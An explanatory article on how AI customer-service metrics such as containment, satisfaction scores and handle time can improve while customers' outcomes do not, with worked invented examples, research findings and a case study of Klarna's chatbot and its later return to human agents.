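# AI customer service: when the reported metrics improved and customers' outcomes did not

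## What do customer service metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

Automated customer service uses software instead of a person to answer customers' questions and carry out their requests. Telephone menus and chatbots with fixed buttons are older forms of it. In the 2020s companies also began to use large language models, which compose replies to customers' own words, and some of these systems can issue refunds or change accounts. To show that such a system works, a company usually reports a headline metric, such as the share of chats that end without a person, the minutes per case or the money saved. The customer outcome is whether the company correctly solved the customer's problem and how much time, money and effort the customer spent in the process. Headline metrics come straight from the support system's logs, while the outcome depends largely on what happens to the customer after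 the conversation ends.

### One contact from start to finish

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how software at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 100 million users, handles "Where is my card?", one of the most common questions it receives. The software greets the customer, looks up the tracking data and compares the delivery status with the expected dates. It then asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge, and offers a new card if nothing else helps.

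The software may have to escalate a contact, which means handing it to a human agent. Nubank's system escalates when a case falls outside its written routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in its reply is low. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, treat the first line of support as a gatekeeper that makes a series of attempts at the problem, each with its own duration and chance of success. After a failed attempt, a human gatekeeper can try again, make a "warm" transfer (stay with the customer and explain the case to the next person) or make a "cold" one (pass the customer on without context). Chatbots can typically make only cold transfers, so the customer has to start again. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait.

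Human agents often work from a script as well. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes support workers on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, who follow decision trees with set responses for common situations. When a chat ends, Taobao invites the customer to rate it from one to five. A customer whose problem persists may come back, which is called a repeat contact (Wang and colleagues call it a retrial).

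What the software can do for customers, and how it can harm them, depends on its type. A scripted bot sorts the message into a list of issue types and follows paths that a developer wrote in advance. For the missing card, it might show a link to a tracking page. A language-model chatbot writes its own sentences, usually based on the company's help pages. It can explain how long delivery normally takes, but it can also state a rule that the company does not have. Nubank's baseline system was this limited type and could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. An AI agent is a language model with access to the company's own systems. Nubank's later versions can read the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement card. An agent can misinform the customer as a chatbot can, but it can also take a wrong action, such as mailing a new card to an old address.

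### Eight common metrics

Support departments describe this process with a small set of ratios. The usual formulas are as follows, though companies vary them.

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Contacts that end in the automated channel without reaching a person | All contacts that enter the automated channel |
| Deflection rate | Requests for help that the company counts as kept away from its human agents | All requests for help, including visits to help pages |
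| Average handle time | Total time spent on contacts | Number of contacts |
| First-contact resolution | Problems solved in the first contact, with no repeat | All problems that customers bring |
| Repeat contact rate | Contacts after which the same customer returns about the same problem within a set period, often seven days | All contacts |
| Customer satisfaction score (CSAT) | Sum of the survey scores | Number of customers who answered |
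| Transactional net promoter score (tNPS) | Promoters minus detractors, in a survey right after the contact | Number of customers who answered |
| Cost per contact | Total cost of running the channel | Number of contacts in the channel |

Call centres measured containment in their telephone menus before they had chatbots. *Containment vs deflection vs resolution*, a guide by the support software vendor My AskAI, gives an example in which 800 of 1,000 conversations end inside the bot, a containment rate of 80%. A customer counts as contained whether they got the right answer, gave up, acted on a wrong answer, or closed the chat and phoned the company instead. The company would need to link its records across channels to connect that phone call to the chat. Parloa makes this point about its own industry's figures in *What is containment rate in a contact center?*

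The containment rate also depends on how a company counts very short calls. 365agents' *What is call containment rate?* explains that some organisations exclude calls shorter than about ten seconds, on the theory that these are misdials, while others keep them in the denominator. Suppose that of 1,000 calls, 200 go to a person and another 100 end within ten seconds. Containment is 80% if the short calls count as contained, 78% if the company drops them, and 70% if it keeps them in the denominator but not in the numerator. Two companies with identical customers could therefore report rates ten points apart.

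Deflection is a broader measure. My AskAI's *What is deflection rate?* defines it to include a help article that answered the question, a community thread, or a chatbot session that ended without escalation. To count the help article, the company has to guess that the reader would otherwise have contacted support. If the reader followed outdated instructions and lost money, there is no support conversation in which anyone could discover this.

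First-contact resolution sounds much closer to the customer outcome, but a person or program has to decide that the problem was solved. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building conversational agents, a session counts as "resolved confirmed" when the customer confirms that it was a success, and as "resolved implied" when it is treated as a success without that confirmation. For agents that run on generative AI, Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* defines an implied resolution as a session that has timed out with no plan still waiting for the customer's input. This is an assumed resolution, meaning that the case counts as solved because the customer stopped replying. Someone who reads a wrong answer, believes it and closes the window can be counted the same way as someone who got real help. Microsoft lets its clients see the confirmed and implied cases separately, but the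 "bot resolution rate" in another part of its documentation adds confirmed and timed-out sessions together and divides by all sessions.

Another method is to judge the transcript. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a checklist for a language model that grades calls. One item is whether the agent resolved the issue. To meet it, the agent must resolve or fully clarify the issue by the end of the call, and the customer must acknowledge this, if only with "okay" or "thanks". This is reasonable evidence about the call, but a customer who says thanks for a promised refund does not yet know whether the money will arrive.

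Companies can instead track the repeat contact rate, the share of contacts followed by another about the same issue. On Taobao, this was 43% within seven days for the chats in Wang and colleagues' data. The measure has the advantage of being based on what customers do. But a seven-day window misses customers who return on the eighth day, and unless the company links its records, the rate also misses those who try a different channel. It can't distinguish customers who gave up from those whose problem was solved, because neither group writes again. If a company infers first-contact resolution from the absence of a repeat contact, every customer who gives up raises the score. The repeat contact rate can also overcount failures, because some people write again only to ask whether a parcel has moved.

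Handle time measures the company's effort. The average chat in the Taobao data lasted 462 seconds. The customer's time also includes the wait for an agent, which Google Cloud's *Glossary of contact center terms* lists as a separate figure, and any time spent afterwards carrying out the advice or undoing it. The *Glossary of Terms* from CCMA, a British industry body, uses "abandoned call" for a call in which the caller hangs up before reaching an agent. Such a call doesn't count towards the agents' average handle time, however long the caller waited, because no human agent handled it.

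CSAT and tNPS come from customer surveys. CSAT measures how satisfied customers say they were with the help, though some companies report the share of satisfied answers instead of the average. tNPS measures how likely customers say they are to recommend the company, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 6 or below are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so 50 promoters and 20 detractors among 100 answers give a score of 30. Both metrics cover only customers who reply. Wang and colleagues studied 680,676 chats, of which 115,243 (17%) received a rating, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. That average excludes customers in the other 565,433 chats, and people who left in frustration may well answer at a different rate from people who were pleased.

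The other weakness of these surveys is timing. Customers answer just after the contact, when a fluent wrong answer can feel much like a fluent right one. Sapling, another software vendor, describes the customer effort score as a survey measure of how much effort it took to resolve an issue. This score comes closer to measuring the burden on the customer, but it also depends on who answers and when. Nubank scores its AI agent and its human experts separately on tNPS. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise the AI agent's score by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to people, but that this lowers the self-service rate, the share of support needs resolved without escalation.

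A chatbot's cost per contact can fall when customers have to write in more than once. Dada and colleagues learned from BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs support desks for universities, that a chatbot has a fixed development cost and a small maintenance cost, and can then take an almost unlimited number of enquiries. Human agents, by contrast, are paid for every hour they work. If a bot costs $100,000 a month and 50,000 customers each write to it once, the cost per contact is $2. If half of them have to write a second time, contacts rise to 75,000 and the cost per contact falls to $1.33, although the company has spent the same amount and solved no additional problems. The calculation leaves out the hours customers lost and any costs that fall on other departments, such as a refund for a wrong charge.

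### Customer outcomes and their substitutes

For the customer with the missing card, a good outcome is a working card arriving soon at the right address, without a fee they did not owe or a week of phone calls. Correctness comes first in this definition, so a polite, quick and cheap conversation that leaves the customer with a false belief about the delivery is a bad outcome, even if the customer rates it five out of five. Escalation to a person can be part of a good outcome if that person solves the problem and the customer did not have to struggle to reach them.

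Companies have practical reasons for not measuring customers' outcomes directly. One is delay. Nubank can log the end of a chat at once, but it learns days later whether the card came. The information is also scattered, because the support desk holds the transcript, the courier knows about the delivery, the billing department sees the disputed fee, and the complaint may go to yet another place. Often the support desk is a separate company. *Customer contact centres* (2017), a service standard from the International Organization for Standardization, states that the client organisation, not the contact centre it hired, is responsible for certain aspects of products and services.

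The same standard requires contact centres to give customers accurate information and to find out how satisfied they are. It leaves each centre and its client to agree on which performance measures to use. A 2016 draft contained an annex of mandatory metrics, but the corresponding annex in the published version offers only guidelines.

Checking outcomes also takes a lot of work, because someone who knows the business has to read each case. After the support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) launched, its developers could track the automation rate daily, and the weekly averages ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%. That rate could not show how often the advice was wrong, so domain experts had to assess 747 interactions. They found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of the interactions in the control group and in 9.3% of those with the new agent. At Nubank, three analysts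 labelled each case in the sets used to test the bank's automated graders, and the majority label was used.

Researchers also tend to prefer what is easy to count. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on the evaluation of AI agents in all fields. Technical metrics such as accuracy or speed appeared in 83% of them, measures of how people fared with the system in 30%, and any follow-up over time in 5%. The review covers published papers, and companies' private evaluations may differ.

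A substitute measure can serve well enough as long as nobody is under pressure to improve it. Goodhart's law describes what happens when there is pressure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about central banks that had adopted monetary statistics as targets, that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who built on a similar phrase by Keith Hoskin. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which improving the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which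 it harms that goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the gap between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that gap is extreme. In customer support, an extreme gap would be a contact that counts as a full success but seriously harms the customer, such as a confident wrong answer about a large refund.

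## How can a support metric improve while customers are worse off?

A bot's containment rate is the share of chats that end without a transfer to a human agent. A company can raise it by building a bot that solves more problems or by making agents harder to find, for instance by removing the "talk to a person" button from the first screen. The support system logs both results the same way. Support metrics can diverge from customers' outcomes for five reasons: customers who give up are counted as successes, unsolved problems return through another channel and are counted as new, the bot keeps the easy cases, few customers answer surveys, and the company shifts work to customers.

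### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Customers bring a company 10,000 problems a month, all of which start with a bot. At first the bot offers a human agent on request. It transfers 5,000 customers and contains the other 5,000. Of the contained customers, 4,200 get a solution, 400 give up and 400 phone the company later. The company then hides the human option behind several more messages.

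| Per month (invented numbers) | Human option visible | Human option hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained by the bot | 5,000 | 7,000 | +40% |
| of these, solved | 4,200 | 4,500 | +7% |
| of these, abandoned | 400 | 1,000 | +150% |
| of these, returned by phone | 400 | 1,500 | +275% |
| Transfers from bot to human | 5,000 | 3,000 | −40% |
| All human contacts (transfers and returns) | 5,400 | 4,500 | −17% |

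The support manager can now correctly report that containment has risen from 50% to 70% and that transfers have fallen by 40%. But the human agents also answer customers who come back by phone, so their total contacts fall by only 17%. If the company cuts its staff by 40%, it will have enough people for only 3,240 of the 4,500 contacts that arrive each month.

The bot contains 2,000 more customers but solves only 300 more problems. Another 600 customers give up and another 1,100 phone. Even if human agents solve every problem that reaches them, the number of customers left without a solution rises from 400 to 1,000.

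The company avoids 900 human contacts, but whether that saves agents time depends on how long return calls take. If a return call takes x times as long as a transferred chat, the agents' workload, measured in transferred chats, is 5,000 + 400x before the change and 3,000 + 1,500x after it. The two are equal when x is about 1.8. If annoyed callers who have to explain everything again take longer than that, hiding the agents has added to the work they do.

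### Giving up counts as success

Suppose a customer asks about a refund, gets an answer that doesn't help, rephrases the question, gets the same answer and closes the window. The company counts the session as contained and, if it uses assumed resolution, as solved too.

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from text chats with human agents. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who type their question while waiting in the queue and then leave without closing the app. An agent eventually picks up the chat, writes a reply and gets no response. In the logs, these customers look the same as those who read the reply and left without saying thanks. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts them as served, which inflates its quality figures.

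Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations were ambiguous in this way, with a range of 3% to 70%. To find out how many of these customers had left, the researchers trained a classifier that used message text and applied it to conversations at a US telecommunications company, where 24.4% were ambiguous. The classifier labeled about half of the ambiguous conversations as abandonments. These made up 71.3% of all abandonment at the company, so its ordinary records would have shown fewer than a third of the people who gave up.

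These customers were waiting for a person, so the percentages may be quite different for people who give up on a bot. Telephone menus have the same ambiguity, though, and Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of customers abandon them. A company also has less reason to look for the problem with a bot, because a waiting bot costs almost nothing, while an agent waiting for absent customers wastes paid time that the researchers estimate at $5,457 per agent per year.

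The length of a chat doesn't show whether the customer's problem was solved. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested language models on simulated complaints and found that customers tended to drop out earlier with weaker models. But a model could also keep a customer talking for many turns without getting closer to a solution.

Measures of speed can also improve when customers give up, because every caller who hangs up shortens the queue for the others. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a calculation for a heavily loaded call centre in which the average speed of answer falls from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 when 3.1% of callers hang up. The callers who stay do get faster service, but the average doesn't cover those who hung up before being served.

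### Unsolved problems return and count as new

Erlang-A, a standard mathematical model of call centres, assumes that callers hang up when their patience runs out and don't call back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines why this assumption fails for call centres that handle SNAP, the US food assistance programme. On average, callers abandoned 54.5% of calls there. People who need food benefits can't switch to another provider, so many have to call again, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

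Customers who first contact a company through a bot often use another channel for their second attempt. For example, a customer chats with the bot on Monday, gets no help and phones on Wednesday. Unless the company links its records, the chat team records a contained contact with no repeat, and the phone team records a new call. Both teams' figures are correct, but the total number of contacts across all channels would still show the problem. Call volumes became a point of dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which withdrew job cuts it had tied to a voice bot.

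Researchers established well before language models that a cheap service channel can increase the use of an expensive one. Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied a large US health insurer whose customers could look up their policies, claims and coverage on a website. They used a quasi-natural experiment and a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over time rather than their levels. Using the website led customers to make 14% more telephone calls.

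Calls fell by 29% on subjects where the website gave a clear answer that was easy to find, but rose substantially where the information was ambiguous. A customer who sees an unfamiliar code next to a rejected claim, for example, has a new question. Some of the additional calls were therefore probably about problems the website had created, yet a company that only counted visits to the site would have taken every visit as a sign of success.

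In *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, Campbell and Frei (2009) studied 40,027 customers of one of the largest US banks who signed up for online banking in 2006 and used it. They matched each with a customer who had signed up but never used it, and who had similar earlier transactions, account balances and years with the bank. The website mostly replaced other automated services, which were already cheap. Among the more active half of users, calls to the automated phone line fell by 59% relative to the matched group and use of cash machines fell by 10%, but branch transactions rose by 9% and calls to human agents by 4%.

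Total transactions rose by 28% in the statistical model, and the raw monthly average for active users roughly doubled. The bank estimated that if a branch transaction costs 1 unit, a call to an agent costs 0.94, a cash machine transaction 0.31, an automated call 0.18 and an online transaction 0.09. Assuming ten online transactions a month, Campbell and Frei estimated that the monthly cost of serving an active user rose by 18%, from 3.62 units to 4.27. Because many of the added transactions were cheap, the same figures imply that the cost per transaction fell by about 40%, from 0.43 to 0.26, which would look like a large saving if the bank reported only that measure.

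This study is better evidence about the bank's costs than about harm to customers. Around 90% of online transactions at the bank were account look-ups, and people may have checked their balance more often because it had become easy. Customers also chose whether to use the website, so matching may not have removed every difference between the groups. Rice Business describes a similar effect in another bank study, where profits fell when customers used all four channels. Some combinations of two or three channels were good for profits, so adding a channel doesn't always raise costs.

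### Easy cases stay with the bot

Companies often compare the bot's average with the human agents' average. The comparison is misleading if the bot and the agents handle different problems, as this second invented example shows.

| Problems solved (invented numbers) | Bot | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 810 of 900 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard problems | 40 of 100 (40%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
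| All problems | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

The human agents do better than the bot on easy problems and much better on hard ones, yet the bot's overall rate is ten points higher because a larger share of its problems are easy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the company responds by sending more hard problems to the bot, the company will solve fewer of them.

The agents' figures also change when a company adds a bot. Suppose an easy problem takes an agent 4 minutes and a hard one takes 12. With equal numbers of each, the average handle time is 8 minutes. Once the bot handles most of the easy problems and hard ones make up 80% of the agents' cases, the average rises to 10.4 minutes, although no agent has become slower. A manager who doesn't know the mix has changed might conclude that the agents are getting worse and that the bot is even more necessary.

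This kind of selection is usually part of the design. In the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, the AI received only standardised issues, which made up less than 10% of chats. Handing frustrated customers to human agents is also selection, as in Nubank's trade-off between satisfaction and automation.

Customers also sort themselves between channels, both by preference and by what has gone wrong. *An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services* (2012) found that they fall broadly into "web avoiders" and "web seekers". *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?* (Buell, Campbell and Frei, 2009) combined a year of transactions by 26,924 customers of a US bank with a satisfaction survey. Customers who did more of their business through human phone agents were clearly less satisfied with the bank. The bank's executives thought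 this was because customers phoned when they already had a problem. If they were right, a channel that handles complaints will look worse than one that handles balance enquiries, however well its staff do their work.

### Few customers answer the survey

A satisfaction score can rise because unhappy customers stop answering the survey. In another invented example, a bot handles 1,000 chats and solves 700 of the problems. Customers whose problems were solved would rate the service 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the rest would rate it 2. If everyone answered, the score would be 3.75. If only 20% of the first group and 10% of the second answered, it would be 4.06.

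Now the bot gets worse and solves only 600. More of the unhappy customers leave before the survey appears, so just 5% of them respond. The true average drops to 3.50, while the reported score rises to 4.14. The response rate falls from 17% to 14%, which few people would notice.

The bias can also make the service look worse than it is, if angry customers are the most likely to respond. In that case, a company that annoys fewer people may see its response rate fall. Without information about the people who didn't answer, the company can't tell which way its survey is biased.

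Some surveys exclude certain customers from the sample. The bank that Buell and colleagues studied phoned randomly chosen customers within 24 hours of a branch visit and asked how satisfied they were with the bank overall. The average was 4.15 out of 5. Customers who did all their banking online could not be in the sample, so the survey did not measure the satisfaction of the people who relied on self-service most.

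### Work moves from the company to the customer

Suppose a customer wants to return a broken kettle. An agent used to spend ten minutes on the phone looking up the order, filling in the return form and booking a collection. Now a bot sends a link in a few seconds, which cuts the company's handle time by nearly ten minutes. But the customer spends an hour finding the order number, filling in the form, photographing the kettle, printing a label and taking the parcel to a shop.

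Campbell and Frei list this transfer of work as one of two ways banks expected online banking to save money; the other was automating or centralising the work of branch staff. They also note that self-service can save customers time, since they don't have to travel to a branch and queue. Whether moving work to customers harms them therefore depends on how much work moves, how much waiting it replaces, and whether people who can't manage it have another way to get help.

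A bot can take up a customer's time even when it fails. In the model by Dada and colleagues, a chatbot makes every attempt its developer programmed before it transfers the customer, because the chatbot's time costs almost nothing. Four failed attempts of three minutes each would take twelve minutes of the customer's time before a cold transfer.

Companies and governments were pushing people towards self-service long before they had AI. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) gives several examples. Lufthansa charged American customers more to book through its call centre than through its website. In Massachusetts, Bank of America charged holders of one type of online account a fee for any month in which they used a human teller. A 2011 Florida law required people to apply for unemployment benefit and take a skills test online. Measures like these raise the use of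 a website whether or not people find it better, and an unemployed person, unlike an airline passenger, can't pay a little more to avoid the website.

A company might use customer retention to check whether people are happy with self-service, but customers can also stay because leaving is too much trouble. In an early study, Campbell and Frei found that users of online banking were more likely to stay with their bank over one, two and three years. However, someone who has typed the details of every regular payment into one bank's website would have to do it again at another.

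Buell and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They calculated what share of each customer's transactions went through self-service in 2003, and checked at the end of 2004 whether the customer was still with the bank. Customers who used self-service more were neither more nor less satisfied. They were more likely to stay only if they used online banking and online bill payment, which take time to learn or set up. The researchers estimated that a customer who did everything through these two would be about 3.3 percentage points more likely to stay than one who dealt only with staff, and controlling for satisfaction hardly changed this figure. Cash machines and automated phone lines, which work in much the same way at every bank, had no such effect.

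The results fit the idea that some customers were stuck, but don't prove it. Buell and colleagues inferred the cost of switching from the retention that satisfaction could not explain, rather than measuring it directly. Some other customer trait might account for that retention. People who organise their bills carefully, for instance, may also rarely change banks.

The study also found that the heaviest users of self-service were slightly more satisfied than other customers. The other customers were less satisfied the more they used channels they didn't prefer. Buell and colleagues concluded that companies should offer self-service but not force it on people. Hiding the human option, as in the first example, increases the bot's use by forcing it on customers who would have chosen a person.

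### What has happened with AI channels

Later research suggests that support metrics can also get worse while customers' outcomes improve. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its telephone menu with a voice-based AI system. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and more of them asked for a person, so the new system was worse when judged by containment or the length of the automated call. But complaints fell, and they stayed lower after the other two effects had faded. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since many dissatisfied people never make one, but they reflect the customer's experience more closely than the number of transfers does.

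The benefit depended on how well the system worked. When it failed to recognise what callers said, complaints and requests for a person increased. For simple requests, complaints fell among both new and experienced users, but for complex ones customers seemed to need practice with the system first. Kumar and Telang had also found that self-service reduced calls when the answer was clear. A language model can explain an unclear insurance claim better than a web page from 2012 could, so some questions that were hard for self-service then are presumably easier now, though a wrong explanation would bring the extra calls back.

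Automation can also rise while the service improves. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* automated 80.8% of its work in a controlled comparison and somewhat more in the weeks after its launch, while customer satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10. A steady score alone is weak evidence, because it can hide a change in who answers the survey. But experts who read a sample of the conversations also found far fewer errors than in the control group, and in a separate check of 722 segments they judged 0.7% to contain a critical error.

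## Why did Klarna return to human agents after its AI met its targets?

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that its new chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality, and he announced a plan to recruit human agents. Klarna kept the chatbot and gave it more work, although many people took his announcement as an admission that it had failed.

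### How Klarna built the chatbot

Siemiatkowski described how Klarna began using AI in customer service in a 2024 podcast, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. The podcast came from Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, which supplied the language model. A team at Klarna first built an assistant for staff who settle disputes, such as when a shop says it sent a parcel and the customer says it never came. About two months after it went into use, the team, which had always had a backlog, ran out of cases. Klarna then tried letting the software answer customers directly.

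Klarna meant to tell customers whenever they were talking to AI, but a bug hid this in a few thousand conversations. Staff read the transcripts and concluded that the AI had done a good job. Siemiatkowski said the most important condition for a wider launch was that customers be at least as satisfied with the AI as with human agents.

The company also improved its manuals, since the software could only follow clear and complete instructions. Human agents got better manuals too, and Siemiatkowski said that both AI and human service improved as a result. Any comparison of Klarna's service before and after the launch therefore includes the effects of both the manuals and the AI.

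### The claims of February 2024

In a press release of 27 February 2024, after the chatbot's first month, Klarna claimed that:

- the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats
- it was doing work equal to that of 700 full-time agents
- its customer satisfaction score was on par with that of human agents
- it resolved customers' requests more accurately, which had led to 25% fewer repeat inquiries
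- customers now resolved their requests in less than 2 minutes, compared with 11 before
- it would improve Klarna's profit by an estimated $40 million in 2024.

The release also stated that customers could still choose a live agent. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about its customer, repeats the release's figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

If the chatbot's 2.3 million conversations were two-thirds of all chats, human agents took about 1.15 million of a total of about 3.45 million. The two-thirds share is not necessarily a containment rate, because Klarna did not say how many of the chatbot's conversations ended with a transfer to a person. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that customers who didn't use the chatbot most often typed "Agent" straight away, which suggests that Klarna left them out of the chatbot's total. But customers who asked the chatbot a few questions before being transferred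 may have been included.

The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried Klarna's chatbot in 2024 and called it "underwhelming" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). It repeated Klarna's help pages and quickly passed him to human support, so it was basically a filter in front of the agents. Orosz also praised it for not making things up. This was one person's experience, but it suggests a cautious chatbot that was unlikely to misinform customers and also unlikely to solve a difficult problem.

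The figure of 700 agents measures workload. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, an interview from early 2024, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. A reduction of 700 is 23% of 3,000, much less than the two-thirds of chats that the chatbot handled. Part of the difference may be work outside chat, such as phone calls and long email exchanges in disputes. The chatbot probably also took the shortest questions.

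Klarna's customer service before the chatbot helps to explain how the chatbot could replace so much work in a month. Siemiatkowski said in 2026 that customers had often contacted Klarna with simple questions, such as whether they had paid. A clear payment page might have prevented some of these contacts without a language model. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (Floyd March, 2025) reports that he had earlier conceded that Klarna was not necessarily the best company at phone menus and FAQs. March suggests that other companies have struggled to match Klarna's results because they already had better self-service.

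Chats fell from 11 minutes to 2 mostly because customers spent less time waiting. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that human agents often ran several chats at once, so customers waited between replies, and he put the average human chat at about 14 minutes rather than 11. The release's numbers fit this explanation. Handling 2.3 million 11-minute conversations one at a time would have taken about 420,000 hours, or 2,600 agents working 160 hours a month. For 700 agents to do it, each would have had to run almost four chats at once.

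Customers who got the right answer in two minutes were better off. But a conversation also ends quickly if the chatbot transfers the customer, as it did with Orosz, or if the customer gives up. Klarna did not say whether its average included these conversations, or whether it counted the time after a transfer.

Klarna did not give the satisfaction scores, the number of survey answers or the response rate. The chatbot and the agents were also probably answering different questions. Siemiatkowski later said that AI often handled basic tasks more efficiently than people, while customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied with a skilled agent. If the chatbot got mostly easy questions, it should have scored higher than the agents overall, so "on par" may be a weaker result than it sounds.

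The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the claim closest to a customer outcome, but Klarna published neither the original rate nor the period within which a second inquiry counted as a repeat. A 25% drop could be a fall from 40% to 30%, which would be a great improvement for customers, or from 4% to 3%, which would affect few of them. Klarna also didn't say whether it counted a customer who chatted first and phoned later. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the key test was whether the AI made fewer and less severe mistakes than people, and that Klarna monitored this very closely, but the company gave no error rate for either.

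The $40 million was a forecast. Siemiatkowski explained that it was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside support firms in 2024 and what it now expected to spend on them. The budget was not public, and in explaining the figure he did not mention the cost of building and running the chatbot.

### From the hiring freeze to the interview

Klarna stopped recruiting, except for engineers, before it launched the chatbot. Siemiatkowski dated the freeze to October 2023 in the CBS News interview, while EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* puts it in December. In *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024), a spokesperson said that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount in 2023 but now played a part in recruitment. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Siemiatkowski hoped to have 2,000 employees in the coming years, down from a peak of 5,000.

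The first public sign of a change came in February 2025, when Siemiatkowski wrote on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans!" (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*).

The interview that made headlines followed on 8 May, a little over fourteen months after the press release. Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reported that Siemiatkowski thought cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried a fuller text, quoted him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said Klarna would now invest in the quality of human support, and that customers should know "there will be always a human if you want".

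Klarna planned to let people log in and work remotely when they chose, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski had in mind students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers. Two agents were working under the scheme at the time of the interview. In the long term, Klarna aimed to replace the few thousand agents it used through outside firms.

### What did "lower quality" refer to?

It is unclear from the quotation whether Siemiatkowski meant that AI had lowered the quality of service, as Ivanova and Fisher both understood him. Klarna had both used AI and outsourced more of its work to save money, and his next sentence was about the quality of human support. According to March, he later complained that outsourced agents had limited knowledge of Klarna's products and followed rigid templates. This would mean that service had suffered at least partly because of the people Klarna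 hired through contractors.

Klarna's next steps fit that explanation better. It kept the chatbot and set out to replace the outsourced agents. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from hiring the freelance agents, still did not replace employees who left. Another spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, told CX Dive that AI would solve "the easy stuff" and people would handle "the moments that matter".

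A week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said in *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He said the chatbot had learned to explain why Klarna had turned a customer down for certain services, which it couldn't do at launch, and was beginning to take on more complex problems. Klarna had a reason to promote this account, because it had told investors that AI was cutting its costs and had paused its plan to sell shares in the United States just the month before. But the Bloomberg interview had already described the new agents as replacements for outsourced workers, so Siemiatkowski did not invent that explanation in response to the headlines.

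The figures that Klarna gave Kantrowitz were almost the same as those from the launch:

| Klarna's figures for the chatbot | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million "errands" |
| Share of customer service chats | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Equivalent in full-time agents | 700 | 800 |
| Satisfaction compared with human agents | On par | Same average |
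| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Length of a chat, compared with human agents | Under 2 minutes, against 11 | 2 minutes, against 11 |

Klarna calls a customer's request an "errand". One errand may take several conversations, so the fall from 2.3 million conversations to 1.3 million errands doesn't show that people used the chatbot less. Dividing each volume by the number of agents gives about 3,300 conversations per agent a month in 2024 and 1,600 errands in 2025.

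The satisfaction, repeat and time figures surprisingly had not moved in fifteen months, even though the chatbot had taken on harder tasks. If this had left the human agents with more difficult cases, their average of 11 minutes should have risen. Klarna may have repeated its original comparison instead of making a new one. Nordstrom's figures also look like the old ones, since the 82% improvement in response times matches a drop from 11 minutes to 2.

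### Common retellings

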